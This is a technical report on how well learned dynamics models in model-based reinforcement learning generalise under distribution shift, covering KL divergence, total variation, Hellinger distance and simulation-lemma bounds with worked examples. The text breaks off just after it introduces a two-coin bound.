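# Generalisation of learned dynamics models under distribution shift: KL divergence bounds and their alternatives

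## What a learned dynamics model is and how its deployment data can differ

A learned dynamics model predicts the next state of a system from its present state and an action, using parameters fitted to recorded data. Engineers use it to try out actions without running the real machine. A planner simulates many candidate manoeuvres in the model and executes only the best one. Control engineers call the fitting step system identification. Reinforcement learning researchers, who study agents that improve their behaviour from feedback, call the whole approach model-based reinforcement learning. Many recent authors call the model a "world model", especially when it predicts camera images.

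Engineers can measure a model's accuracy only on the situations they recorded, but they need it to be accurate in later situations, when a different controller chooses the actions. Those situations can be far from any in the recordings. A distribution-shift bound guarantees an upper limit on the model's error in use, based on its training error and a measure of how far the later situations are from the recorded ones.

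### A helicopter and its vocabulary

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study two tasks for a simulated helicopter, hovering and flying a "nose-in funnel", in which it circles an axis with its nose pointing inward. The helicopter's state, s, is a list of 21 numbers that describe it at one instant, and an action, a, is a setting of its four controls. Every 0.05 seconds the helicopter moves to a new state, s'. The transition law, T*(s' | s, a), is the probability (for continuous states, the probability density) of landing in s' after action a in state s. The outcome is random because gusts, in the form of random forces and torques, hit the helicopter at each step.

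A policy π is a rule for choosing an action from the state, possibly with some randomness. An autopilot is a policy, and a human pilot can be treated as one here. Running a policy produces a trajectory s1, a1, s2, a2, and so on. One hovering test lasted 400 steps, or 20 seconds.

The learned model T^ is used in place of T*. For hovering, T^ was linear. It multiplied the helicopter's deviation from the hover state by one matrix and the change in the controls by another, and learning meant estimating corrections to the two matrices from observed transitions. The definitions below would also apply if T^ were a neural network with millions of parameters.

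Most shift bounds ignore the order of events and use only how often each situation comes up. The state-action occupancy of a policy is the distribution that holds this information, pooled over time steps:

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_{t ≥ 1} γ^(t−1) · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a when π is in control)

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one. One can draw from this distribution by starting a flight, stopping it at each step with probability 1 − γ, and keeping the state-action pair at which it stopped. With γ = 0.99, the average flight lasts 100 steps, or five seconds.

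The training distribution P is the distribution of state-action pairs in the fitting data, and the deployment distribution Q is their distribution when the model is in use. If the helicopter model is fitted to an expert's flights, P is the expert's occupancy, which fills a thin tube around the path the expert flew. An optimiser then searches for the policy with the lowest cost under T^. That policy, whose occupancy is Q, flies differently from the expert and leaves the tube for regions where T^ can only extrapolate. Ross and Bagnell describe this same case, in which the resulting control is poor.

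Optimising the controller against the learned model causes part of the drift. Suppose the expert rarely entered some region, and the model happens to underestimate the cost of flying through it. An optimiser that minimises predicted cost will send the helicopter there. Q therefore tends to concentrate where errors in T^ make the predicted cost too low, which Ross and Bagnell expected to be common in practice. Their remedy was to fly each new controller, add its data to the existing data and refit the model.

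### Three parts of the error in use

Let ℓ(s, a) be the loss, a number between 0 and some ceiling B that measures how far the model's prediction at (s, a) lies from the truth. Write E_P[ℓ] for the average loss when the pairs come from P, E_Q[ℓ] for the average when they come from Q, and E_n[ℓ] for the average over the n recorded pairs. Then

E_Q[ℓ] = E_n[ℓ] + (E_P[ℓ] − E_n[ℓ]) + (E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ])

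This is an identity and holds for any model whatever. It earns its place because each part has a different cure.

Engineers lower E_n[ℓ], the error on the training sample, by fitting the model more closely or by choosing a richer class of models. Within a given class, this error can have a minimum above zero. In one version of the hovering task, for example, the controls took effect one step late, and a model that predicts from the current state alone cannot represent such a delay. This is misspecification, meaning that no model in the class equals T*. Classical guarantees in system identification require the true system to belong to the class, and Ross and Bagnell wrote their paper largely to remove that assumption.

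The gap between sample and training distribution, E_P[ℓ] − E_n[ℓ], exists because the recordings are finite. If the model was fixed before anyone looked at the data and the n pairs are independent, Hoeffding's inequality for averages of bounded quantities keeps the gap below B·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.014 for ten thousand pairs and 0.0014 for a million. The gap can be larger in practice, because a model fitted to the same data needs an extra term for the richness of its class, and consecutive moments of one flight are far from independent. It still closes as recordings accumulate, typically in proportion to 1/√n.

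The shift gap, E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ], is the difference in expected loss between the deployment distribution Q and the training distribution P, and it has no explicit dependence on the sample size n. Another thousand hours of expert flight data would nearly eliminate the sampling gap but leave the shift gap roughly unchanged. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats the shift gap as the added loss from changing distributions and points out that classical generalisation theory controls only the gap between the sample and P. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) makes the same separation in a bound for learning in general. Its three terms are the discrepancy between source and target, the difference between the best losses achievable in each, and a statistical term, and only the statistical term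 shrinks as the sample grows. Bounds for learned dynamics models under shift are attempts to cap the shift gap.

### Other states, or other physics

Deployment can depart from training because the helicopter visits other states while the air and the rotor behave as before. It can also depart because the air and the rotor behave differently. The probability of a trajectory makes the distinction exact. For a policy π it is a product,

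μ(s1) · π(a1 | s1) · T*(s2 | s1, a1) · π(a2 | s2) · T*(s3 | s2, a2) · …

where μ is the distribution of starting states. Divide this probability for the deployed policy by the same probability for the policy that collected the data. If μ and T* are the same in both, they cancel, and only ratios of action probabilities remain. If the transition law has changed, ratios of transition probabilities remain as well.

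Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, review a factorisation of this sort and fairly criticise the literature for blurring the parts that the factorisation separates. A policy that chooses actions in regions with little data has a coverage problem, which is not evidence that the dynamics have changed. The corresponding terms in statistics are covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs while the rule from input to output stays the same, and concept shift, a change in the rule. For a dynamics model, the input is the pair (s, a) and the output is the next state.

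A learned dynamics model can fail when the distribution of visited state-action pairs shifts, even if the physics stays the same. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained world models on expert demonstrations of one task and tested them on another task in the same environment, with the same physics. In the training task, Push-T, an agent pushes a block to a target pose. In the test task, Avoid-T, it has to steer around the block, which takes only ordinary two-dimensional movement. Each state factor and each action in Avoid-T is familiar from training, but their combinations are rare because the experts moved towards the block whenever they were far from it.

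A model can fit such data well while almost entirely ignoring the action. In states where the expert policy π nearly always does the same thing, the model only needs to predict the average over the expert's choices, ∫ T*(s' | s, a) π(a | s) da. Nam and colleagues intervened on the actions and found the model less sensitive to them in such states. Models given the true state instead of images also got worse at prediction and planning, so poor vision cannot be the whole explanation. Two models can agree everywhere in the training data but disagree about what happens when the agent turns away from the block, and accuracy under P cannot distinguish them.

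A change in the dynamics is harder to handle. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) give the example of a self-driving car that has driven only on dry, sunny roads and then meets a blizzard. The same steering angle and speed now take the car somewhere else. They study imitation, in which a policy copies an expert's actions, but the difficulty applies directly to dynamics models too.

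Training data alone cannot show how large a learned model's error will be in deployment. Suppose that in one future the law T* continues to hold, and in another a different law, T', replaces it after the model is fitted. The recordings are identical in both futures, so the fitted model T^ is identical too, but its error in the second can be anything up to B, depending on T'. A guarantee therefore needs outside information, such as an assumed limit on how far the law can move or observations from the new conditions. Goel and colleagues use such observations by giving their learner unlabelled trajectories from the test environment, and they allow it to stop when it cannot act reliably.

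A similar argument applies to regions that P never visits, even if the physics is unchanged. Zhao considers a region with zero probability under P and positive probability under Q, and two target rules that are opposite inside it and agree everywhere else. Both rules produce the same training data, so any learner is wrong in that region for at least one of them. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, add that the usual definition of concept shift also fails there, because a conditional distribution is unique only where the input distribution has positive probability. A physical system still has a definite T* in such regions, but it can't be inferred from the recordings without assuming something about how T* varies from place to place.

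Occupancy shifts and dynamics changes can also occur together. *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (2025) defines shifted dynamics as the case where two environments share states, actions and rewards but have different transition laws for at least one state-action pair. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), mild perturbations to the dynamics of a simulated clinical system at each state-action pair can accumulate over many steps into a substantial shift in the states visited. An engineer who sees only that prediction error has risen cannot tell which of the two happened, and Wibowo and colleagues leave diagnosing an unknown source as an open problem.

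The bounds in question here deal with the occupancy shift. T* stays the same in training and deployment, and Q differs from P.

### Density ratio, KL divergence and total variation

The density ratio dQ/dP gives, at each state-action pair, how many times more often deployment visits it than training did. It equals 1 everywhere if nothing has shifted, 5 at a spot that deployment visits five times as often, and 0 at a spot that deployment abandons. It matters because it turns an average under Q into a weighted average under P:

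E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[(dQ/dP) · ℓ]

This equation is the exact form of a change of measure, a step that bounds an average under Q using an average under P and some measure of the distance between them. It requires Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that any set with zero probability under P must also have zero probability under Q. If the new controller has any chance of entering a region that the expert has no chance of entering, the ratio's denominator is zero there and the equation fails.

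Nobody knows the ratio at every point of a 21-dimensional state space, so bounds work with summaries of it. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average under Q of its logarithm. Writing x for a state-action pair,

KL(Q||P) = Σ_x Q(x) · ln(Q(x)/P(x))

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous states. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. The divergence is zero only when Q and P coincide, and it is infinite when absolute continuity fails.

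Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to the same event:

TV(Q, P) = ½ · Σ_x |Q(x) − P(x)|

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the best possible test can distinguish two distributions from a single sample (Tulsiani, 2025, *Information and Coding Theory*, lecture notes).

For example, let P be a fair coin and let Q land heads with probability 0.6. The density ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 at heads and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 at tails, so KL(Q||P) = 0.6·ln 1.2 + 0.4·ln 0.8 = 0.1094 − 0.0893, or about 0.020 nats. The total variation distance is TV = ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. If one of the two coins is picked at random and tossed once, the best strategy for identifying it is to guess Q on heads and P on tails. This is right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing without seeing the toss.

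Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV(Q, P) ≤ √(KL(Q||P)/2)

For the coins, the right-hand side is about 0.1003, slightly above the true 0.1, but the bound can be much looser. If the training coin lands heads 99% of the time and the deployment coin is fair, KL(Q||P) is about 1.61 and Pinsker's inequality gives 0.90, while the total variation is 0.49. If the coins are swapped, so that the training coin is fair, KL(Q||P) drops to 0.64 and the total variation is still 0.49. KL therefore depends on the order of its arguments, and KL(Q||P) grows fast when something rare in training is common in deployment. That is the dangerous case for a dynamics model, so every shift divergence here has the form D(Q||P).

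Other sources use different conventions. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), a standard reference, uses D(P||Q) with the average taken under P, so P and Q are swapped relative to this report. It also omits the factor ½ in total variation, which therefore ranges from 0 to 2 and changes the constant in Pinsker's inequality.

### A divergence between Q and P, and another between T* and T^

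This theory uses KL divergence and total variation to measure both distribution shift and prediction error. KL(Q||P) measures the shift by comparing two distributions over state-action pairs, and the learned model does not appear in it. KL(T*(· | s, a) || T^(· | s, a)) measures prediction error at a single pair (s, a) by comparing the true and predicted distributions over next states. Its average over P is a training error.

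Engineers measure prediction error with the KL divergence partly because it is easier to work with than the L1 distance. Ross and Bagnell's analysis uses the L1 distance between T* and T^, which is twice the total variation. But a recorded transition is a single draw from T*(· | s, a), so an engineer cannot compute that distance from the recordings. The KL divergence is the average of ln T*(s' | s, a) − ln T^(s' | s, a) over the true next states, and its first term does not depend on the model. Minimising the divergence therefore amounts to maximising the likelihood that T^ assigns to the recorded next states, which for a linear model with Gaussian noise is ordinary linear regression. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL prediction error averages 0.02 under P, the total variation between T* and T^ averages at most 0.1 under P.

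That 0.1 still applies only to P. How large it can become under Q depends on the shift divergence D(Q||P), which a better fit does not change if the data and the deployed policy stay the same. To lower the divergence, engineers have to collect data somewhere else or keep the policy closer to the data they have.

The ceiling B also depends on the loss. It is 1 for the total variation distance between T* and T^, and 2 for the L1 distance. The KL prediction error has no ceiling, because a model can assign almost no probability to something that then happens. It therefore cannot be used as ℓ in any bound that uses B.

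## From one-step prediction error to trajectory error

A planner usually feeds each predicted state back into the model to get the next one, and it scores a manoeuvre by the total reward along the simulated path. An error at one step therefore changes the starting point of every later step. The simulation lemma bounds the error in total reward in terms of the average one-step prediction error. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh on exploration.

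Let r(s, a) be the reward for one step, a number between 0 and r_max. For the hovering helicopter, it could be highest at the hover point and decrease with distance. The return of a flight is r(s1, a1) + γ·r(s2, a2) + γ²·r(s3, a3) + …, where γ is the discount from the occupancy formula. J(π) is the average return of policy π in the real system, and J^(π) is its average return when the model T^ generates every transition. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100.

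### Swapping the model for the real system

The proof uses a sequence of hybrid trajectories. In hybrid k, the real physics T* produces the first k transitions and the model T^ produces the rest. Hybrid 0 is fully simulated, so its average return J_0 equals J^(π). As k grows, J_k approaches J(π), because the model then affects only rewards with a weight of γ^k or less.

Neighbouring hybrids differ in a single transition. Hybrids k − 1 and k both reach the pair (s_k, a_k) under the real physics, and both follow the model from s_{k+1} onwards. All that differs is whether T^ or T* draws s_{k+1}. Write V^(s) for the return that the model predicts from state s onwards. Then

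J_k − J_{k−1} = γ^k · E[Δ(s_k, a_k)], where Δ(s, a) = Σ_{s'} (T*(s' | s, a) − T^(s' | s, a)) · V^(s')

and the average runs over the pairs that π reaches at step k in the real system. Adding these differences for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on cancels every intermediate J_k and leaves

J(π) − J^(π) = Σ_{k ≥ 1} γ^k · E[Δ(s_k, a_k)] = (γ/(1 − γ)) · E_Q[Δ]

The last step only applies the definition of the occupancy, whose weights are (1 − γ)·γ^(k−1), and the derivation is exact so far. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives the same identity.

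The bound comes from a crude estimate of Δ. V^ lies between 0 and M = r_max/(1 − γ), and its average is the integral, over u from 0 to M, of the probability that V^ exceeds u. "V^ exceeds u" is an event, and T* and T^ disagree about the probability of any event by at most their total variation. So |Δ| is at most M · TV(T*, T^), and

|J(π) − J^(π)| ≤ (γ · r_max/(1 − γ)²) · E_Q[TV(T*, T^)]

Total variation appears here because the argument uses only the range of V^. Some function with that range attains a gap of exactly M · TV.

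One factor of 1/(1 − γ) counts the steps at which an error can happen, and the other is the reward at stake after each error. Jiang keeps the reward at stake as a separate quantity and calls the accumulation linear in the horizon, while *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) multiplies the two factors and calls it quadratic, but both describe the same kind of inequality. According to the survey, this growth is why some researchers simulate fewer than about ten steps at a time.

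With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor is 9,900, so an average one-step total variation of 0.001 allows the predicted return to be off by as much as 9.9 out of a maximum of 100. An average of 0.01 allows an error of 99, which makes the bound practically vacuous.

### Where the shift enters

The lemma averages the model's error under Q because each swap in the proof happens at a pair that the deployed policy reached in the real system. The error therefore matters only at those pairs, in proportion to how often the policy reaches them. Training, however, controls the same error averaged under P.

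Suppose a model is perfect except in one region, where its total variation from the truth is 1. The expert spent 0.1 per cent of the recorded time in that region, and the new controller spends 20 per cent of its time there. The average error is therefore 0.001 under P and 0.2 under Q. Putting the training figure into the lemma would bound the error in the return by 9.9, but the correct bound is 1,980, which is too large to guarantee anything. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) describes the same failure in a model that is 99 per cent accurate on average but gets one crucial transition wrong, which an optimiser then learns to visit repeatedly.

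If the hybrids run the model first and the real physics afterwards, the result is a mirror image of the lemma, in which the average is over the model's own occupancy. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses this version. That occupancy can be sampled by running the model, but measuring the error there is harder, because the simulated states may be absent from every recording or impossible for the real machine to enter.

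### How loose the lemma is

Lobel and Parr show that the usual bound overcounts error. Suppose a system has two states that each lead back to themselves forever, with a reward of 1 per step in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The model is correct except that it moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability ε at each step. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the true return from state 1 is 100 and the predicted return is about 50, so the error is about 50, whereas the bound allows an error of 99.

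The model cannot leak the same probability twice. After t steps it still has a share (1 − ε)^t in the right place, but the usual argument lets it misplace another ε of the whole at every step, even after nothing is left to misplace. In the derivation above, the slack enters where M replaces V^. The exact identity gives the right answer for this system, because the model's own leak keeps V^ near 50. For known rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr replace the bound by

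1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

which never exceeds the largest possible return, and which the two-state system attains exactly. Their condition is that the one-step error stays below ε in every state, and recordings from P cannot establish that. With only an average to go on, an engineer can still recover part of the loss by computing the actual range of V^, which depends on the model alone.

Total variation also counts errors that do not affect the return. Dann and colleagues give the example of an environment with a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static has a large trajectory error but predicts every policy's return perfectly.

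### From log loss to total variation

An engineer cannot compute total variation from the recordings, because in a continuous state space they almost never contain the same state-action pair twice. With only one recorded next state for each pair, the obvious estimate compares the model with a distribution that puts all its probability on that state. The total variation between the two is 1 for every model with a smooth density, so the estimate cannot distinguish good models from bad ones. Jiang calls total variation hard to estimate or minimise directly, though he allows for exceptions.

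Log loss, the average of −ln T^(s' | s, a) over the recorded transitions, needs only one next state per pair, and minimising it is the maximum likelihood fit described earlier. Dann and colleagues write out how it relates to the KL prediction error:

E_P[−ln T^(s' | s, a)] = E_P[KL(T* || T^)] + E_P[entropy of T*]

The entropy measures how random the true next state is and does not depend on the model. Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities bound the expected total variation distance using the KL term: E_P[TV(T*, T^)] ≤ √(E_P[KL(T* || T^)]/2).

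An engineer can use log loss to rank models, but a log loss of 2.3 nats does not show how far a model is from the truth, because the engineer does not know how much of the 2.3 is entropy. A low log loss on the sample also does not guarantee a low KL divergence under P. If a model gives probability zero to a rare event that can occur under P but is missing from the sample, its KL divergence from the truth is infinite.

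### Squared Hellinger distance and the maximum likelihood guarantee

Statisticians avoid this problem by measuring the error of a maximum likelihood fit with the squared Hellinger distance,

D_H²(p, q) = Σ_x (√p(x) − √q(x))² = 2 − 2·Σ_x √(p(x)·q(x))

with integrals for continuous states. It runs from 0 to 2, so it can serve as the loss ℓ in a shift bound, with B = 2. For the fair coin and the coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time it is 0.0101. The square root of that, 0.1006, lies just above their total variation of 0.1, and in general TV ≤ D_H.

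Suppose that the engineer has N candidate models, that T* is one of them, and that T^ is the candidate with the highest likelihood on n independent transitions whose state-action pairs come from P. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_P[D_H²(T*, T^)] ≤ 2·ln(N/δ)/n

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) states this guarantee for policies that imitate an expert, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) states it for models that generate a sequence from a given context. A dynamics model is the case where the context is (s, a) and the sequence is just the next state.

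For any candidate M, the average of √(M(s' | s, a)/T*(s' | s, a)) over one recorded transition is at most 1 − ½·E_P[D_H²(T*, M)]. The product of these square roots over n independent transitions therefore has an average of at most exp(−n·E_P[D_H²(T*, M)]/2). By Markov's inequality, each candidate's product exceeds N/δ times its average with probability at most δ/N, so with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the N products does. The selected candidate T^ has at least the likelihood of T*, so its product is at least 1. Hence 1 ≤ (N/δ)·exp(−n·E_P[D_H²(T*, T^)]/2), and taking logarithms gives the guarantee.

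The guarantee relies on the square root of the likelihood ratio, whose average always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the logarithm of the ratio can average to minus infinity. Suppose a coin lands heads 99.9 per cent of the time and a rival model gives heads probability 1. A hundred tosses contain no tails about 90 per cent of the time, and the rival then has the higher likelihood. Its squared Hellinger distance from the truth is only 0.001, well below the guaranteed bound of 0.074 for N = 2 and δ = 0.05.

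With a million candidate models, a million independent transitions and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is about 0.000034, so the average total variation under P is at most 0.0058. The simulation lemma at γ = 0.99 multiplies this by 9,900, which allows an error of up to 57 out of 100 even without distribution shift. Reducing this bound to 10 would take about 33 million transitions. For infinite classes, Rohatgi and colleagues replace N by the number of models needed to approximate the whole class. For sequence models that exponentiate and normalise a linear function of d features, the guarantee is then roughly d/n.

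### Chain rules over a whole trajectory

Summing total variations step by step is wasteful, and comparing whole trajectories does better. In the product that gives a trajectory's probability, replacing T* with T^ changes only the transition factors. The logarithm of the ratio is a sum over steps, so over H steps

KL(T* trajectories || T^ trajectories) = Σ_{h=1..H} E[KL(T*(· | s_h, a_h) || T^(· | s_h, a_h))]

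with each average taken over the pairs that the policy reaches in the real system. This is the chain rule for KL, and it is exact.

Squared Hellinger distance has only an approximate version. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, quote it as

(1/7)·D_H²(trajectories) ≤ Σ_{h=1..H} E[D_H²(step h)] ≤ H·D_H²(trajectories)

A guarantee for a simulator needs the inequality on the left, which loses only a constant. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) state the simulation lemma in two forms, one using the distance between whole trajectory distributions and the other using the errors at each step. With H = 100 steps, no discounting, and the average squared Hellinger error of 0.000034 from the example above, adding up the total variations at each step bounds the total variation between trajectories by 0.58. The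 inequality on the left gives √(7 · 100 · 0.000034), or about 0.15. If returns run from 0 to 100, the predicted return is off by at most 15 instead of 58. For a fixed average error per step, the trajectory bound grows as √H, while the sum grows as H. The trajectory bound still requires the error to be averaged over the state-action pairs met in deployment.

The factor of H on the right comes from counting the same error at many steps. Suppose that, with probability ε, the first transition takes the real system into a region where the model assigns probability zero to every transition that follows. Simulated and real trajectories agree in all other cases, so the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectory distributions is 2ε. The sum over steps is about 2εH because it counts the error again at every later step.

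### When no candidate is correct

The maximum likelihood guarantee assumes that T* is in the class. Under misspecification, the usual form of a guarantee has two parts, a multiple of the error of the best model in the class and an estimation error that shrinks as n grows. Xu and colleagues worked out how both parts depend on the length H of the sequence, for models that predict each element of a sequence from the elements before it and that engineers fit by log loss. The answer depends on the divergence. In their summary, N is the number of candidate models for one step, and logarithmic factors in the failure probability δ are left out:

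| | KL over the whole sequence | Squared Hellinger over the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the best model's error | constant | grows as H |
| Estimation error, separate model for each step | H·ln(H·N)/n | H·ln N/n |
| Estimation error, one model shared by all steps | H·ln N/n | ln N/n |

The results in the Hellinger column come from Foster and colleagues and from Rohatgi and colleagues. The factor of H in that column applies to practical methods, which minimise a sum of losses over the steps. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that no such method avoids this factor. They also analysed an estimator that achieves a constant factor by comparing the likelihoods of whole sequences, but it requires a min-max optimisation over products of H ratios and is impractical to compute.

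Xu and colleagues conclude that the growth under Hellinger is an artefact of the metric, which is only partly convincing. Under KL, the multiple of the best model's error stays constant as H grows, but that error itself normally grows with H. If the best one-step model has a KL error of 0.001 at every step, then by the chain rule its error is 0.1 over 100 steps and 1 over 1,000. Both analyses cover the same log-loss fit, so changing the metric does not improve the trajectories it generates. The KL analysis does have a practical advantage, because its extra factor of H is in the estimation error, which more data can reduce.

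Their lower bound for the estimation error under KL is less relevant to physical systems than the table suggests. The proof covers models with separate parameters for each step. The extension to shared parameters relies on allowing the true law to vary from step to step, but the helicopter's physics is the same at every step.

The KL results also assume that, at every step and after every history, the true probability of an outcome is at most e^G times the model's probability. This keeps the KL error of any single prediction at or below G, which lets averages over a finite sample settle near their expectations. If the assumption also held at every state-action pair met in deployment, the KL prediction error would be bounded and could serve as ℓ with B = G. But ordinary Gaussian dynamics models violate the assumption, because the ratio of two Gaussian densities with slightly different means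 grows without limit in the tails. Rohatgi and colleagues, who use the same assumption, can drop it by mixing a little of the true probability into each candidate, but this requires knowing the true probabilities, as when one model learns to copy another.

None of these results covers a change of policy. Xu and colleagues state that controlling KL on the training distribution does not ensure validity under distribution shift.

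### Squared error, deterministic models and smoothness

Practitioners often report that errors compound badly in learned models, and worse than in model-free methods. Jiang finds this puzzling, because the simulation lemma's linear accumulation is the best one can hope for in general from one-step data, and most model-free methods do no better. He suggests that the loss is responsible. Much work in deep reinforcement learning trains a deterministic model, s' = f(s, a), to minimise the squared distance between predicted and recorded next states, instead of training a stochastic model with log loss.

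A model can have a small squared error and still have a large total variation distance from the real system. When both the model and the system are deterministic, the total variation is 0 if their predictions coincide and 1 otherwise, so the lemma's bound is vacuous for a model that misplaces the helicopter by a millimetre at every step. When the system is random, minimising squared error can produce a prediction that never comes true. For example, if a gust pushes the helicopter one metre left or right with equal probability, the best single prediction under squared error is that it stays where it is.

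Squared error controls total variation when the system has Gaussian noise of a known size σ and the simulator adds that noise back. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two such Gaussians whose means differ by m is at most m/(2σ). A one-millimetre error with one centimetre of noise gives at most 0.05. For a fixed error, the bound grows as the noise shrinks, and it is uninformative once σ falls to m/2, since total variation never exceeds 1.

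The evidence for Jiang's explanation is suggestive. He cites a 2017 study by Talvitie, in which models trained on raw pixels generated images that the real system could never produce, and their errors often accumulated badly. A model with a small total variation error would mostly generate possible images. Results on imitation give similar support. Foster and colleagues studied behaviour cloning, which copies an expert by supervised learning. They proved that, for a deterministic expert and a fixed range of total reward, replacing the count of wrong actions with log loss removes a factor of H from the guarantee. When they trained imitators with log loss on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall from the expert did not grow with the horizon. However, their experiments concern policies, and a direct test of Jiang's claim would vary only the loss of a dynamics model.

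Deterministic models do work in some domains, and Jiang attributes this to smooth value functions. Suppose that V^ changes by at most L times the distance between two states. For a deterministic system with true next state f*(s, a), the exact identity then gives

|J(π) − J^(π)| ≤ (γ·L/(1 − γ)) · E_Q[‖f*(s, a) − f(s, a)‖]

and total variation drops out. If the return changes by at most 2 per metre and the average prediction error under Q is one centimetre, the predicted return at γ = 0.99 is off by at most about 2 out of 100. For random systems, the Wasserstein distance between T* and T^ plays the same part. Linear control with quadratic costs fits the argument well. The value function is quadratic in the state, so it is smooth in this sense on any bounded region, and squared error coincides with log loss under Gaussian noise.

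Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that such smoothness is common. A small push to a robot's leg can make it fall and collect poor rewards for a long time, so the return changes abruptly at the edge of stability. Even a finite L can be of order 1/(1 − γ), which restores the quadratic horizon factor. Smoothness is most plausible for a system that stays well inside its stable region, but an optimised controller may not keep it there.

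The choice of loss also determines which kind of coverage a guarantee needs. Some planners, following MuZero, train the model to predict the rewards of recorded action sequences, without comparing predicted states to observed ones. In a random environment, a wrong model can have a lower loss than the true one, even with unlimited data. Jiang constructs a two-step case in which the true model's loss is 1/2 and a wrong model's is 1/4. He also constructs a deterministic system in which deployment visits no state-action pair more than twice as often as training did. With a likelihood-trained model, E_Q[TV(T*, T^)] would then be at most twice E_P[TV(T*, T^)], but with the reward-prediction loss, the number of trajectories needed to tell a wrong model from the right one grows exponentially with the horizon.

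## The KL divergence bound on deployment error

The simulation lemma requires a bound on the error under Q, and the usual way to get one from the training error under P is through KL(Q||P). The loss ℓ can be, for instance, the total variation distance between T* and T^.

### The Donsker-Varadhan inequality

Take any function g of the state-action pair for which E_P[e^g] is finite. Then

E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln E_P[e^g]

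The right-hand side contains g only through an average under P. The proof is short. Write r for the density ratio dQ/dP. Ignoring the points where r is zero can only lower the average of e^g under P, and at the remaining points one can multiply and divide by r:

E_P[e^g] ≥ E_P[r · (e^g / r)] = E_Q[e^(g − ln r)]

The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm:

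ln E_Q[e^(g − ln r)] ≥ E_Q[g] − E_Q[ln r] = E_Q[g] − KL(Q||P)

Moving the KL term to the other side gives the inequality. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (Li and He, 2026) uses essentially this proof to compare the training of a large model with that of a smaller model that learns from its outputs. The two sides are equal when g is ln r plus a constant, a function that increases with how much more common an input is in deployment than in training. The inequality can be loose when g is unrelated to the shift.

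### The square-root bound

To use the inequality on a loss, one has to control E_P[e^g]. A loss is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under P if, for every real number λ,

ln E_P[e^(λ(ℓ − E_P[ℓ]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2

A Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality, so roughly speaking the condition rules out tails heavier than a Gaussian's. Now put g = λℓ with λ > 0 into the Donsker-Varadhan inequality and divide by λ:

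E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + KL(Q||P)/λ + λσ²/2

A small λ inflates the KL term and a large λ inflates the last one. Their sum is smallest at λ = √(2·KL(Q||P))/σ, which gives the standard bound

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + σ·√(2·KL(Q||P))

By Hoeffding's lemma, a loss between 0 and B is sub-Gaussian with σ = B/2 under any P. For B = 1, the bound becomes E_P[ℓ] + √(KL(Q||P)/2). Pinsker's inequality gives the same bound, because the expected loss under P and Q differs by at most their total variation distance. The bound is vacuous once the divergence reaches 2 nats, because it is then at least 1, the maximum possible loss.

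Squared error with Gaussian noise is neither bounded nor sub-Gaussian. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) covers sub-gamma losses, which can have heavier tails than sub-Gaussian ones. For these losses, λ²σ²/2 becomes λ²σ²/(2(1 − cλ)), with λ below 1/c, and the bound gains a term, c·KL(Q||P). Suppose a model's position error under P is Gaussian with a standard deviation of one centimetre. The squared error then averages 1 cm² under P, with σ = √2 and c = 2, and for a shift of 0.5 nats the bound on its average under Q is 1 + 1.41 + 1 = 3.41 cm².

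More training data does not shrink the shift term, although some statements of the bound seem to imply that it does. The bound in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) has the sample size N in the denominator under the square root, because the average loss over N samples has a sub-Gaussian parameter smaller by a factor of √N. But the KL divergence between two sets of N independent samples is N times the divergence between single samples. If the KL term refers to whole sets, as the argument requires, this factor of N cancels the N in the denominator.

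### The two-coin bound

The square-root bound's serious weakness is that it adds the same amount to a training error of 0.1 as to one of 0.0001. A better bound for losses between 0 and 1 comes from the data-processing inequality, which limits how much any summary of a sample can tell us about the distribution it came from.

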